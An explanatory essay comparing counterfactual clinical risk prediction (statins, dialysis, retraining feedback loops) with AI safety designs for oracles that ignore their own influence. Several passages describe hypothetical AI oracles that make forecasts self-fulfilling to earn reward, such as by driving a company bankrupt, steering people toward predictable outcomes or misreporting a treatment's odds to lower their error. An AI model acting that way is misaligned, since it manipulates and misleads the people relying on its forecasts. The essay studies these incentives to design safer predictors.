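# What counterfactual clinical risk prediction teaches about AI predictors that ignore their own influence

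## What does it mean for a prediction to ignore its own influence?

Counterfactual prediction means estimating what would happen under a condition that may not hold. For example, one might estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack if she never took a certain drug, or a company's profit if nobody had published a forecast of it. Medical statisticians developed methods for this because doctors act on risk scores, and acting on a score changes the outcome. Some AI safety researchers have since proposed predictors that would answer the same sort of question, but their concern is that a very capable forecasting system could use its forecasts to influence events.

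Family doctors in the UK use a score called QRISK3 to help decide who should start on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The score estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) gives the treatment threshold in UK guidelines as a 10 percent risk, and the effect of statins in trials as a 25 percent cut in risk. Suppose a man's risk without the drug is 16 percent, and his score is also 16 percent. His doctor prescribes a statin, and his risk falls to 12 percent. Among a hundred men like him, about sixteen would have a heart attack or stroke without statins, and about twelve do with them. The other four avoid one because their high scores led their doctors to prescribe the drug.

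In the AI case, by contrast, a prediction can make itself true. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) imagine a question-answering system that earns reward for accurate answers about share prices. It forecasts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the system enough, they pull out, the company goes bankrupt even if it was sound before the forecast, and the system earns full reward.

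### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating (many authors write "self-negating") if it makes the outcome less likely. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs an act and describes nothing. Their everyday example is a navigation app that names the fastest road out of a concert and so causes a traffic jam on it.

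Both kinds can occur in the same hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a model of hospital readmission with a model of mortality. A high readmission score leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high mortality score, and the patient then dies.

Influence of this sort is often the purpose of a prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about AI, noting that anyone who asks for a list of future risks hopes the predictions will be self-defeating. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether the influence did any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre wants to spare dying cancer patients needless side effects,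 so it gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, their survival gets worse, and the model separates the two groups more sharply than before. The paper calls a model "self-fulfilling" if it ranks patients at least as well after deployment as before it. The paper also proves, for a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for deciding whom to treat.

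### Potential outcomes

Statisticians distinguish these cases by giving each person several potential outcomes, one for each condition they might want to ask about. The man with the 16 percent score has one potential outcome with statins and one without. Only one of the two will happen, so nobody will observe the other.

Let X be what is known about a person at the time of prediction, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. Let A be 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if anyone sees the prediction and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, and a superscript gives the condition: Yᵃ⁼⁰ is the outcome if the person is never treated, Yˢ⁼⁰ is the outcome if nobody sees the prediction, and Yˢ⁼¹ is the outcome if somebody does. The untreated risk, P(Yᵃ⁼⁰ = 1 | X), is the probability of the event without treatment for people with the same X. The usual-care risk, P(Yˢ⁼⁰ = 1 | X),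 is different because a doctor who doesn't see the prediction may still prescribe treatment because of a blood pressure reading. Once doctors see the prediction and act on it, the relevant quantity is the score-guided risk, P(Yˢ⁼¹ = 1 | X).

The superscript is easy to confuse with looking up the patients who happened to go untreated. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading that can be, using a model built on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model gives a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11 percent. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the figure to 8 percent. That drop is not a reason for her to stop her pills. Most likely the women on medication had a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, and that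 history explains both the prescription and the higher risk. The 8 percent therefore describes women who were not on the drug, rather than what would happen to this woman if she came off it.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions needed to estimate a hypothetical patient's risk without treatment from data on recorded patients.

Exchangeability means that, among people with the same X, those who got the treatment or the score started with the same prospects as those who did not. It fails when something outside X influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, as past high blood pressure probably did in New Zealand. This failure is called confounding.

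Consistency means that the outcome observed when a case actually occurs is the same outcome that the hypothetical version of that case refers to. It would fail if patients changed their habits on learning that no treatment existed, because today's untreated patients don't have that knowledge.

Positivity means that the case to be predicted has a non-zero probability for every kind of person. If doctors treat all patients of a certain type within a year, the records contain no data on how such patients fare untreated after that.

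Exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to justify, because more data on X can't reveal a factor that nobody recorded. Random assignment avoids this problem because a coin toss is unrelated to any patient's prognosis.

### Why anyone would want an AI to forecast an unread world

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to limit what a dangerous AI could do, but the oracle can still influence events because people read its answers and act on them. If the designers score the oracle on how events actually turn out, its score can rise either because it predicts events more accurately or because people's responses to its answers make those answers come true.

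The bankrupt company is an extreme instance of the latter. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give a milder one, a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it forecasts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so something about the system other than accuracy determines which one it gives. They also argue that a system scored on accuracy would benefit from a more predictable world, and that the most predictable worlds may be terrible for people. This argument about incentives assumes a system that can work out its own effect on events, whereas the stock market example requires only that people trust the forecast.

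Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the issue with 26 invented companies. When a forecast is public, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast figure. If a company would make 6 with nobody reading the forecast (Yˢ⁼⁰ = 6), publishing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and publishing 7.8 instead leads to 8.88. Repeated updates approach 10.5, the only forecast that comes true once published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). A prediction that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it is called a self-consistent prediction, or a fixed point.

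So both 6 and 10.5 could be called the right answer. The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is 6. A safety researcher has reason to prefer 6 because an unread answer can't change the outcome, and the oracle therefore earns nothing by trying to steer it. But an investor who takes 6 as a forecast of the published accounts will be wrong by 1.8.

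A doctor deciding whether to prescribe treatment is in a better position than that investor. She needs to know the patient's risk without treatment to make that decision, even though the patient's actual risk will be different if she prescribes. For an oracle's readers, a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it may be only a substitute for a prediction of what will actually happen. They accept the substitute because asking what will actually happen gives the system a reason to influence the outcome.

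### Three things "ignoring influence" can mean

People who say that a predictor ignores its own influence may be talking about the question it answers, the data it learned from, or what its training rewarded. A predictor can ignore its influence in any one of these senses without doing so in the others.

A prediction can ignore its own influence because the question it answers, its target, leaves that influence out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking an AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is deleted at once. Clinical researchers do something similar when they predict risk without treatment, using data that include people who were treated. Xu and colleagues used the records of 1,678,727 people in England who were not on statins at the start, of whom 237,806 started them during follow-up. They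 built a model with a term for statins, fixed the effect at the 25 percent risk reduction found in trials, and then predicted risk as though nobody would start taking them. For men aged 65, the average ten-year risk was 18.5 percent, against 17.3 percent from a model that ignored statin use. The extra 1.2 points depend on the assumption, which Xu and colleagues state, that the drug works equally well for everyone.

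A model may be trained only on outcomes that its output could not have affected, for instance because the records predate it. New clinical scores are normally in this position, but *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that predictions derived without any interventions prompted by the model may stop being accurate once the model prompts some. Such data also don't determine whether a model will account for its own influence. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle's historical training records contain no case in which its answer mattered. Those records fit a system that forecasts what will actually happen, including the effects of its answer, as well as they fit one that forecasts what would happen if it had never answered. Training cannot distinguish the two systems, and their forecasts would differ only in use.

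A predictor can also ignore its own influence in the sense that it has no incentive to use it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's released outputs. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the results of deployment do not feed back into training even indirectly, as they would if engineers kept whichever version made the smallest errors after release. Such a predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, because its designers treat a released answer as one more event whose consequences it can estimate. Its influence therefore remains part of the question it answers. *AI Safety* (2026) states that the system can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not increase its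 training objective. The missing reward may not be enough to keep a trained system from steering outcomes, and the safety proof of Bengio and colleagues assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favour them by accident.

The reverse is also possible. An oracle could answer a question about a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose that answer to serve some purpose in this one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose the answer their friends will like best.

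Incentives can be a concern for clinical models as well as for AI, even though a risk equation with a dozen coefficients has no purposes. A hospital that compared several models after deployment and kept the one that ranked patients best could end up with the radiotherapy model. Bengio and colleagues forbid engineers to choose between versions based on errors measured after release for the same reason.

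### How the two problems might correspond

Machine-learning researchers have already applied some of medicine's causal methods to predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction itself as a cause of the outcome, much as an epidemiologist treats a drug. It shows that researchers can learn the effect of a new model's predictions from data gathered under an old model if, for each X, the old model could also have produced those predictions, a condition close to positivity. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds the practical requirement that someone record the predictions while collecting the data.

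A risk score affects a patient mostly through one decision, the prescription, so a statistician can ask about either A or S. But a published forecast can affect a company through investors, suppliers, journalists and other forecasters, so there is no single treatment to remove. The comparison for an oracle therefore has to be based on S.

The table presents the correspondences as a hypothesis to test and lists the condition each one depends on. The pairing of confounding with leaked influence looks the weakest. Hiding answers at random removes confounding by design, but people may still ask a second oracle the same question and act on its answer. Epidemiologists would more likely call that interference, which occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

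| In the clinic | For an AI oracle | The pair matches only if |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score that a clinician sees | An answer that people read | Seeing the output (S = 1) has an effect that one can separate from the effects of X |
| A holdout set: people chosen at random for whom nobody produces or sees a score | An erasure event: a randomly chosen occasion on which the answer stays hidden from everyone and serves only for scoring | Outcomes in the hidden cases show what Yˢ⁼⁰ would have been in the others |
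| Confounding: something that influenced who got treatment also influences the outcome | Leaked influence: the hidden answer, or a substitute for it, still affects events | Both faults distort the estimate of the missing world in ways that similar remedies can correct |
| Positivity: every kind of patient sometimes goes without the treatment or the score | The unread case really occurs, for every kind of question | Learning about the missing case requires some real instances of it |

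## Which world should the prediction describe?

Anyone who predicts a patient's ten-year risk has to assume something about the treatment the patient will get during those ten years. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven and colleagues set out four assumptions that researchers make, often without saying so. They adapted these from European Medicines Agency guidance on clinical trials, where participants may start an extra drug partway through and analysts have to decide how to count them.

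### Four risks for one dialysis patient

Let T be the time until the event, V the time until treatment starts and t the end of the prediction period. X is again the information available at the start. The four targets are:

- The ignore-treatment risk, P(T ≤ t | X), counts every event before time t, whether or not the patient has started treatment by then. QRISK3 targets this risk, because its developers left out people already on statins but took no account of who started them later.
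- The composite risk, P(min(T, V) ≤ t | X), counts the event or the start of treatment, whichever comes first. It suits treatments that are themselves a sign of trouble, such as an operation on a blocked artery that would otherwise have caused a heart attack.
- The while-untreated risk, P(T ≤ t, T < V | X), counts only events that happen before treatment starts, such as deaths on the waiting list for a liver.
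- The hypothetical risk, P(T⁰ ≤ t | X), is the untreated risk. T⁰ is the time until the event if treatment never starts. An example is a couple's chance of pregnancy without IVF.

Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four from a Dutch study of 2,045 people who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, to show how much they can differ. The event was death and the treatment was a kidney transplant. During follow-up, 749 people received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The model used only age and type of dialysis as predictors, as it was an illustration and not meant for clinical use.

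A 50-year-old who starts haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood outside the body, would have a 59 to 62 percent chance of dying within ten years if nobody performed transplants (the range covers four estimates from the same records). With transplants as available as they were in the study, that chance is about 43 percent. The chance of dying within ten years before getting a transplant is about 34 percent. The chance of being alive after ten years without a transplant is 5 percent, so the composite risk of either dying or getting a transplant is 95 percent.

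Subtraction gives only a rough picture of a hundred such patients, because the figures come from separate models. About 34 die waiting for a transplant and 61 get one, of whom about 9 die within the ten years. The remaining 5 patients are still on dialysis at the end of that period.

Each of these figures answers a reasonable question. A patient who wants to know her prospects should hear 43 percent, and if she asks whether a kidney will come in time, the 34 percent is relevant. A health ministry planning dialysis places would want the composite risk. But according to van Geloven and colleagues, only the hypothetical risk can inform the decision to start treatment, because the other three depend on the treatment policy in force when the data were collected. The 43 percent would be higher if fewer patients had got transplants, so a doctor would be wrong to take it as a sign that a patient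 could manage without one.

Researchers often don't state which risk they are predicting. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. For five of the models, researchers stopped following patients at transplant, which implies the hypothetical risk, but they did not explain how this affected the meaning of the predictions. For another five, they said nothing about transplants.

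Using a prediction that reflects patients' usual care to decide whether they need that care can be dangerous. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted death among people in hospital with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had been giving them intensive care, which worked. Sending them home would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

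The opposite mistake also occurs. The same paper cites a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 gave their main aim as helping doctors decide whether to start it. The models in those 11 studies predict only what happens if the doctor starts ECMO.

### Withholding a score does not withhold treatment

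For a new score, the ignore-treatment risk in older records is the usual-care risk, P(Yˢ⁼⁰ = 1 | X). This differs from the untreated risk because doctors who can't see a score still treat patients based on everything else they know.

Suppose a score gives the same number to everyone in a group of patients. Half of them are frail, with an untreated risk of 60 percent, and half are robust, with an untreated risk of 20 percent. The score does not include frailty, but clinicians can recognise it at the bedside. Treatment halves each patient's risk. Without the score, clinicians treat 80 percent of the frail patients and 20 percent of the robust ones. When they see the score, they treat everyone.

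| | Frail patients | Robust patients | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Clinicians decide without the score | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18% | 27% |
| Clinicians see the score and treat everybody | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The untreated risk is 40 percent, the usual-care risk is 27 percent and the score-guided risk is 20 percent. If a hospital hid the score from its doctors for some patients, it would see 27 events per hundred of those patients, since half of them would still get treatment. It would have to withhold the drug from all of them to observe the 40 percent risk.

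The difference matters when a doctor acts on the prediction. Suppose side effects make the drug worthwhile only for patients whose untreated risk is above 30 percent. A doctor who knows that this group's untreated risk is 40 percent will prescribe the drug, but one who mistakes the predicted 27 percent for the untreated risk will not. If every doctor makes this mistake, the group's actual risk rises from 27 to 40 percent. Most of the harm falls on the frail patients, whose risk rises from 36 to 60 percent because the doctors trusted the score over what they could see for themselves.

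The 27 is the right number for measuring the effect of introducing the score, which is the 7-point difference between 27 and 20. The 20-point difference between 40 and 20 is the effect of treating everyone rather than no one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should care about the 7-point difference, because its doctors would have treated half of the group anyway.

Usual care is also a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. *Prediction meets causal inference* points out that one could define a hypothetical risk in which treatment starts exactly when the clinicians in the data would have started it, and that this would be the ignore-treatment risk. In practice, that policy is often hard to identify. It may differ between hospitals, and it changes when guidelines do. If the clinicians in the example began to treat all frail patients immediately, the usual-care risk would fall to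 24 percent with no change in anybody's health or in the drug.

### The same choice for an oracle

An oracle's designers face the same set of options.

| Question in the clinic | Risk in the example | Counterpart for an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What if nobody gets treatment? | 40% | Nobody acts on information of this kind, whether it comes from the oracle or from elsewhere |
| What if nobody sees the score? | 27% | Nobody reads the answer, but people still act on whatever else they know |
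| What if clinicians see the score? | 20% | People read the answer and respond, so it is right only if it is self-consistent |
| What if they treat, and what if they don't? | 20% and 40% | The oracle gives a separate forecast for each action people might take |

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle belongs in the second row, usual care, because it reports the expected value of some quantity given an erasure event, during which the rest of the world carries on. A reader who places it in the first row can make the same mistake as the doctor with the 27.

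Suppose a banking regulator asks such an oracle whether a certain bank will fail this year. The bank has a 50 percent chance of failing if left alone, but will survive if the regulator steps in. Even without the oracle, her staff would notice the trouble nine times out of ten. The correct answer if no one reads it is therefore 5 percent (a one in ten chance that they miss the trouble, times 50 percent). If the regulator reads "5 percent" and moves her staff to other banks, the chance of failure becomes 50 percent. The oracle had no incentive to mislead her, and its answer was accurate for the world it described, but as in the asthma case, that accuracy depended on monitoring that stopped because of the answer.

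The prediction that assumes nobody reads it would have helped her with a different decision, whether to add anything to what her staff already do. An oracle that makes this assumption when listing future dangers will give low odds to those that existing precautions would catch. This helps someone looking for gaps in the precautions, but it is dangerously misleading for someone looking for precautions to cut. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which treats self-defeating predictions as desirable when people ask about future risks, addresses people looking for gaps.

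Some questions also have no useful answer in the unread world. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer can be informative only if somebody tries the treatment when that answer stays hidden. If people would try it only on the oracle's recommendation, nobody tries it in the unread world, so there is no result to predict.

### Forecasts for each action

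The last row of the table avoids some of this trouble by attaching each forecast to an action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when that is enough. They call a forecast correct if it equals the probability that results from announcing it, which is the self-consistency condition. Such a forecast may not exist. In their example, policy makers introduce social distancing only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents this outcome, which is otherwise certain. A forecast above one half therefore makes the probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so no forecast is correct.

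Suppose the forecaster now gives two numbers, the chance of many cases with distancing and the chance without it. The correct numbers are 0 and 1. The policy makers read the forecast and choose distancing, and both numbers are still correct, because the forecast affected only which action they took, not what follows from each action. Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly publishes temperature projections for several emissions scenarios and leaves governments to decide which one comes about.

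Conditioning works this way if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing left out of the model influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are also necessary in one sense. If we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when these conditions hold.

This condition is hard to meet, even in medicine. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the UK guidelines that recommend considering statins above a 10 percent QRISK score also tell doctors to encourage changes such as quitting smoking and losing weight first. A high score can frighten a man into quitting smoking, which lowers his risk whether or not he takes a statin. A forecast conditional only on statins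 would miss that effect, so the forecaster has to include smoking and weight among the actions. The second half of the condition fails in the running example, where frailty affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, and clinicians' notes may not record it.

A public forecast could prompt an endless list of actions. The banking regulator's case is somewhat simpler because she has one main way to intervene, but depositors might also read the forecast and act on it.

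Conditional forecasts also leave an incentive problem. Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work in which this guarantee fails. In medical terms, a doctor can choose between treatment A, which cures half of patients, and treatment B, which cures a quarter. She picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50 and 25 percent, the doctor chooses A, and the average squared error is 0.25, because a fifty-fifty event is the hardest to predict. A dishonest forecaster reports 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B. The doctor then chooses B, which halves the patient's chance of a cure but lowers the forecaster's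 average error to about 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because nobody received A.

Designers fear that an oracle trained on its score will steer people towards predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general prevent this, even for a forecast-invariant target. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster by how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Another is to estimate how hard the outcome was to predict and correct for that, so that steering people towards predictable outcomes doesn't raise the score. The first remedy gives the oracle a stake in what happens in the world, which the designers of a disinterested predictor set out to avoid.

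### Is the unread world the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if the asker never read its answer. The asker knows she will read it, so the premise is already false when she asks. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world.

Heitzig aims this objection at two earlier proposals for non-agentic predictors, but it fits one better than the other. It applies to the counterfactual oracle and to any design that asks for a probability on the assumption that someone deletes the answer. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), instead describes asking the system how likely an event would be if it were to output a particular answer q, and repeating this for different values of q. Those questions are about worlds in which the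 answer does come out.

Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer. But several answers may be self-consistent. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. An announced probability of 0.1 comes true because investors withdraw their money. An announced 0.9 also comes true, because everyone works harder and invests more. So would 0.8, but it is unstable, because announcing a slightly different figure would set off reactions that move the actual probability further from 0.8. The founder's question doesn't determine which of the three the oracle should announce, yet the choice greatly affects her chances of success.

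An ordinary scoring rule would be a bad way to choose among self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for yes-or-no events, the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score is always either the highest or the lowest one available. For the founder, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 0.16 at 0.8. A forecaster rewarded by this score would avoid 0.8 and have no preference between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the founder would probably fail in one case and succeed in the other.

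Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code outside the predictor, which they call the scaffold. The predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible answer, and the scaffold selects among the self-consistent ones. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. Somebody still chooses the founder's future, but the scaffold's selection criteria are written down and people can audit them.

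Heitzig's own solution is to report a set of probabilities rather than one. The procedure starts with the probability of success if the oracle declines to answer. It adds the probability that would result from announcing that figure, then the probabilities that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and continues until there is nothing new to add. The result is the smallest set that still contains the resulting probability of success however a reader narrows it down. The Knaster-Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that such a set exists.

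If the answer has to be an interval, it often runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent value that repeated announcements would reach. This holds when a higher announced number never makes success less likely and announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the single numbers in it would. Heitzig puts the founder's chance at 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing 0.4 disappoints investors and lowers the chance to about 0.31, and further rounds lower it to 0.1, so the interval is 0.1 to 0.4. Armstrong and O'Rourke's company has a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and the same reasoning gives an interval of 6 to 10.5, provided investors respond to the middle of a range.

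This removes the oracle's discretion but passes some of it to the designers. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed set that includes every self-consistent value, which in the founder's case ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and he leaves open which set is better. The narrower set omits 0.9 because someone starting from 0.4 would never get there. But a founder might well think that the most useful thing the oracle could have told her was that 0.9 is also self-consistent.

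### When the wrong world is the one to ask about

Clinicians have a good reply to Heitzig, at least for decisions about treatment. Anyone choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen under each, though she will take only one. A doctor can therefore use an estimate of a patient's untreated risk to decide whether to prescribe, even if the estimate no longer applies once she does.

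Requiring a score to be self-consistent, meaning that it matches the risk that results from using it, can harm patients. Consider patients whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. Suppose the share doctors treat rises steadily with the score, from none at 10 percent to all at 50 percent. A score of s percent then produces an average risk of 60 − s percent. For example, a score of 50 percent leads doctors to treat every patient, which lowers the risk to 10 percent. The only self-consistent score is 30 percent, at which doctors treat half of the patients and leave the other half at 50 percent risk, for an average of 30 percent.

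That score passes any check against outcomes, but it is no use to anyone deciding on treatment. No patient has a 30 percent risk: half of them have 10 percent and the other half have 50. The untreated half run five times the risk they need to, and they do so because the score was low enough to remain correct. A score of 50 percent would have led the doctors to treat everybody, after which it would have been wrong about every one of them. (With a strict cut-off, say treatment for every score above 20 percent, no stable score exists, as in the Covid example.)

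Heitzig's method would report an interval rather than 30 alone. If doctors treat none of these patients when there is no score, the procedure starts at 50, adds 10, and stops with the interval from 10 to 50 percent. The interval contains both numbers the doctor needs, but she can't tell from it which number goes with which decision. A conditional forecast of "50 percent without treatment, 10 percent with it" would give her that information.

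The clinical reply has its own limits. Besides the baseline risk, doctors need to know how much a treatment would lower it, since an untreated risk of 50 percent calls for a different response if the drug brings it down to 48 than if it brings it down to 10. For statins, doctors can get that effect from trials. More generally, Lin and colleagues point out that an ordinary prediction model can't show which of several treatments or lifestyle changes would lower a person's risk most. For the same reason, van Geloven and colleagues, in *The risks of risk assessment*, ask for predictions under each option that the doctor is considering. The reply also justifies only the 40 percent in the running example, not the 27. A counterfactual oracle gives the equivalent of the 27, so its designers can't simply reuse the doctors' defence. They would also need to tell readers what people were going to do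 anyway.

Heitzig is right about people who have to prepare for what will happen, such as the investor waiting for the published accounts or a hospital manager counting beds. If the score in the running example is already in use, the manager should plan for 20 events per hundred patients. Planning for 27 would leave her with seven spare beds, and planning for 40 would leave her with 20. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest care planning and psychological support as suitable uses for models that make no allowance for treatment, and both depend on the patient's real prospects. But the score affects those prospects once doctors have it, so a figure from older records will become inaccurate even for these uses.

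For some purposes, it doesn't matter which world the forecast describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. In their experiment, publishing any company's unread profit raises its actual profit by 30 percent. Someone who only wants to know which of the 26 companies will earn the most can therefore use the unread figures, even though they are too low for every company except one that has no profit to raise.

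Decisions about whether to act, including most warnings, need the baseline, preferably alongside a forecast for each alternative. If a warning had to stay true after people read it, it could mention only dangers they would fail to prevent. When there are only a few possible actions, the conditional forecast works for the doctor, and it can work for the planner too once she knows which action people will choose. The founder can't list the possible actions, because her investors, employees and competitors can respond in any number of ways. She can get a figure that predicts what would happen if nobody read it, which gives the oracle no incentive to steer her but will be out of date once she has read it. Or she can get a range of self-consistent figures, which somebody has to trust the oracle to work out honestly.

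## What do recorded outcomes hide once predictions have been acted on?

People usually have to estimate these figures from records. Records from before a score came into use contain the effects of clinicians' decisions. Later records also contain the effects of the score, and you can't separate the two from the outcomes alone.

### Retraining on outcomes the score has changed

The group described earlier has a risk of 40 percent if nobody is treated, 27 percent if clinicians decide without the score, and 20 percent if they treat everyone. A hospital trains a score on its older records, so the score for this group is 27 percent. The hospital tells clinicians to treat anyone who scores above 25 percent. They treat the whole group, and 20 percent fall ill. A year later, the hospital retrains the score on the new outcomes. The new score is 20 percent, which is below the cut-off, so clinicians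 go back to their own judgement and the risk returns to 27 percent.

| Year | Score, from the previous year's outcomes | What clinicians do | Patients who fall ill, per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Decide for themselves | 27 |
| 2 | 27% | Treat everyone | 20 |
| 3 | 20% | Decide for themselves | 27 |
| 4 | 27% | Treat everyone | 20 |

Each score accurately reflects the previous year's risk but not the risk in the year clinicians use it. Over the cycle, an average of 23.5 patients per hundred fall ill, so the hospital gets half the benefit it would have had from keeping the first score. If clinicians withheld treatment because a score was below 25, the risk in those years would be 40 percent. The average would then be 30 patients per hundred, which is higher than the 27 before the hospital used any score.

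Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success". *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, by Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, summarises their argument that using a model changes clinicians' decisions and therefore outcomes, so the associations the model learned no longer hold. A statistician who checked the score in year 2 would find 27 predicted and 20 observed, and might conclude that it overestimates risk, when the gap is the benefit the hospital was hoping for. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may look the least accurate.

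In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse the effects of repeated retraining more generally. They assume that each round has new patients, that nothing else in the world changes, and that higher scores lead to more intervention. They also assume that each new score matches the last round's outcomes perfectly, which rules out errors from small samples. Let h(s) be the risk that results when clinicians act on a score of s. Each retraining then replaces s with h(s). Because higher scores lead to more intervention, which lowers risk, h(s) falls as s rises, and there is exactly one self-consistent score, where h(s) = s.

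The effect of repeated retraining depends on how strongly clinicians respond to the score. If their response is mild enough, the retrained scores converge. If, near the self-consistent score, a one-point rise in the score lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, the retrained scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score was the self-consistent one.

The patients with a 50 percent risk untreated and 10 percent treated are on the border between these cases. For them h(s) = 60 − s, so the retrained scores alternate between 50 and 10 without settling. Suppose instead that doctors respond half as strongly, treating only half of these patients at a score of 50. Then h(s) = 55 − s/2, and the scores run 50, 30, 40, 35, 37.5 and so on, approaching 36.7. At 36.7 the score agrees with the outcomes, which looks like success, but doctors treat only a third of these patients,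 down from half at the original score of 50. Liley and colleagues show that the settled score does not in general prevent as many bad outcomes as the same treatment budget could. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce a score that performs worse once in use, so a hospital might turn down a real improvement.

The bias can also affect a single predictor. In another of Liley and colleagues' examples, a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the scores and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. The database still lists those patients as taking it, because it recorded their prescriptions at the time of scoring. A score retrained on these records will underestimate the drug's danger.

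If acting on a prediction makes it come true, retraining entrenches the error. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a heart-lung machine, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance. Patients like this one go without it and die, and after retraining, the model gives them a zero percent chance. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save many of them, but there could never be evidence of this in the records, because none of them received it.

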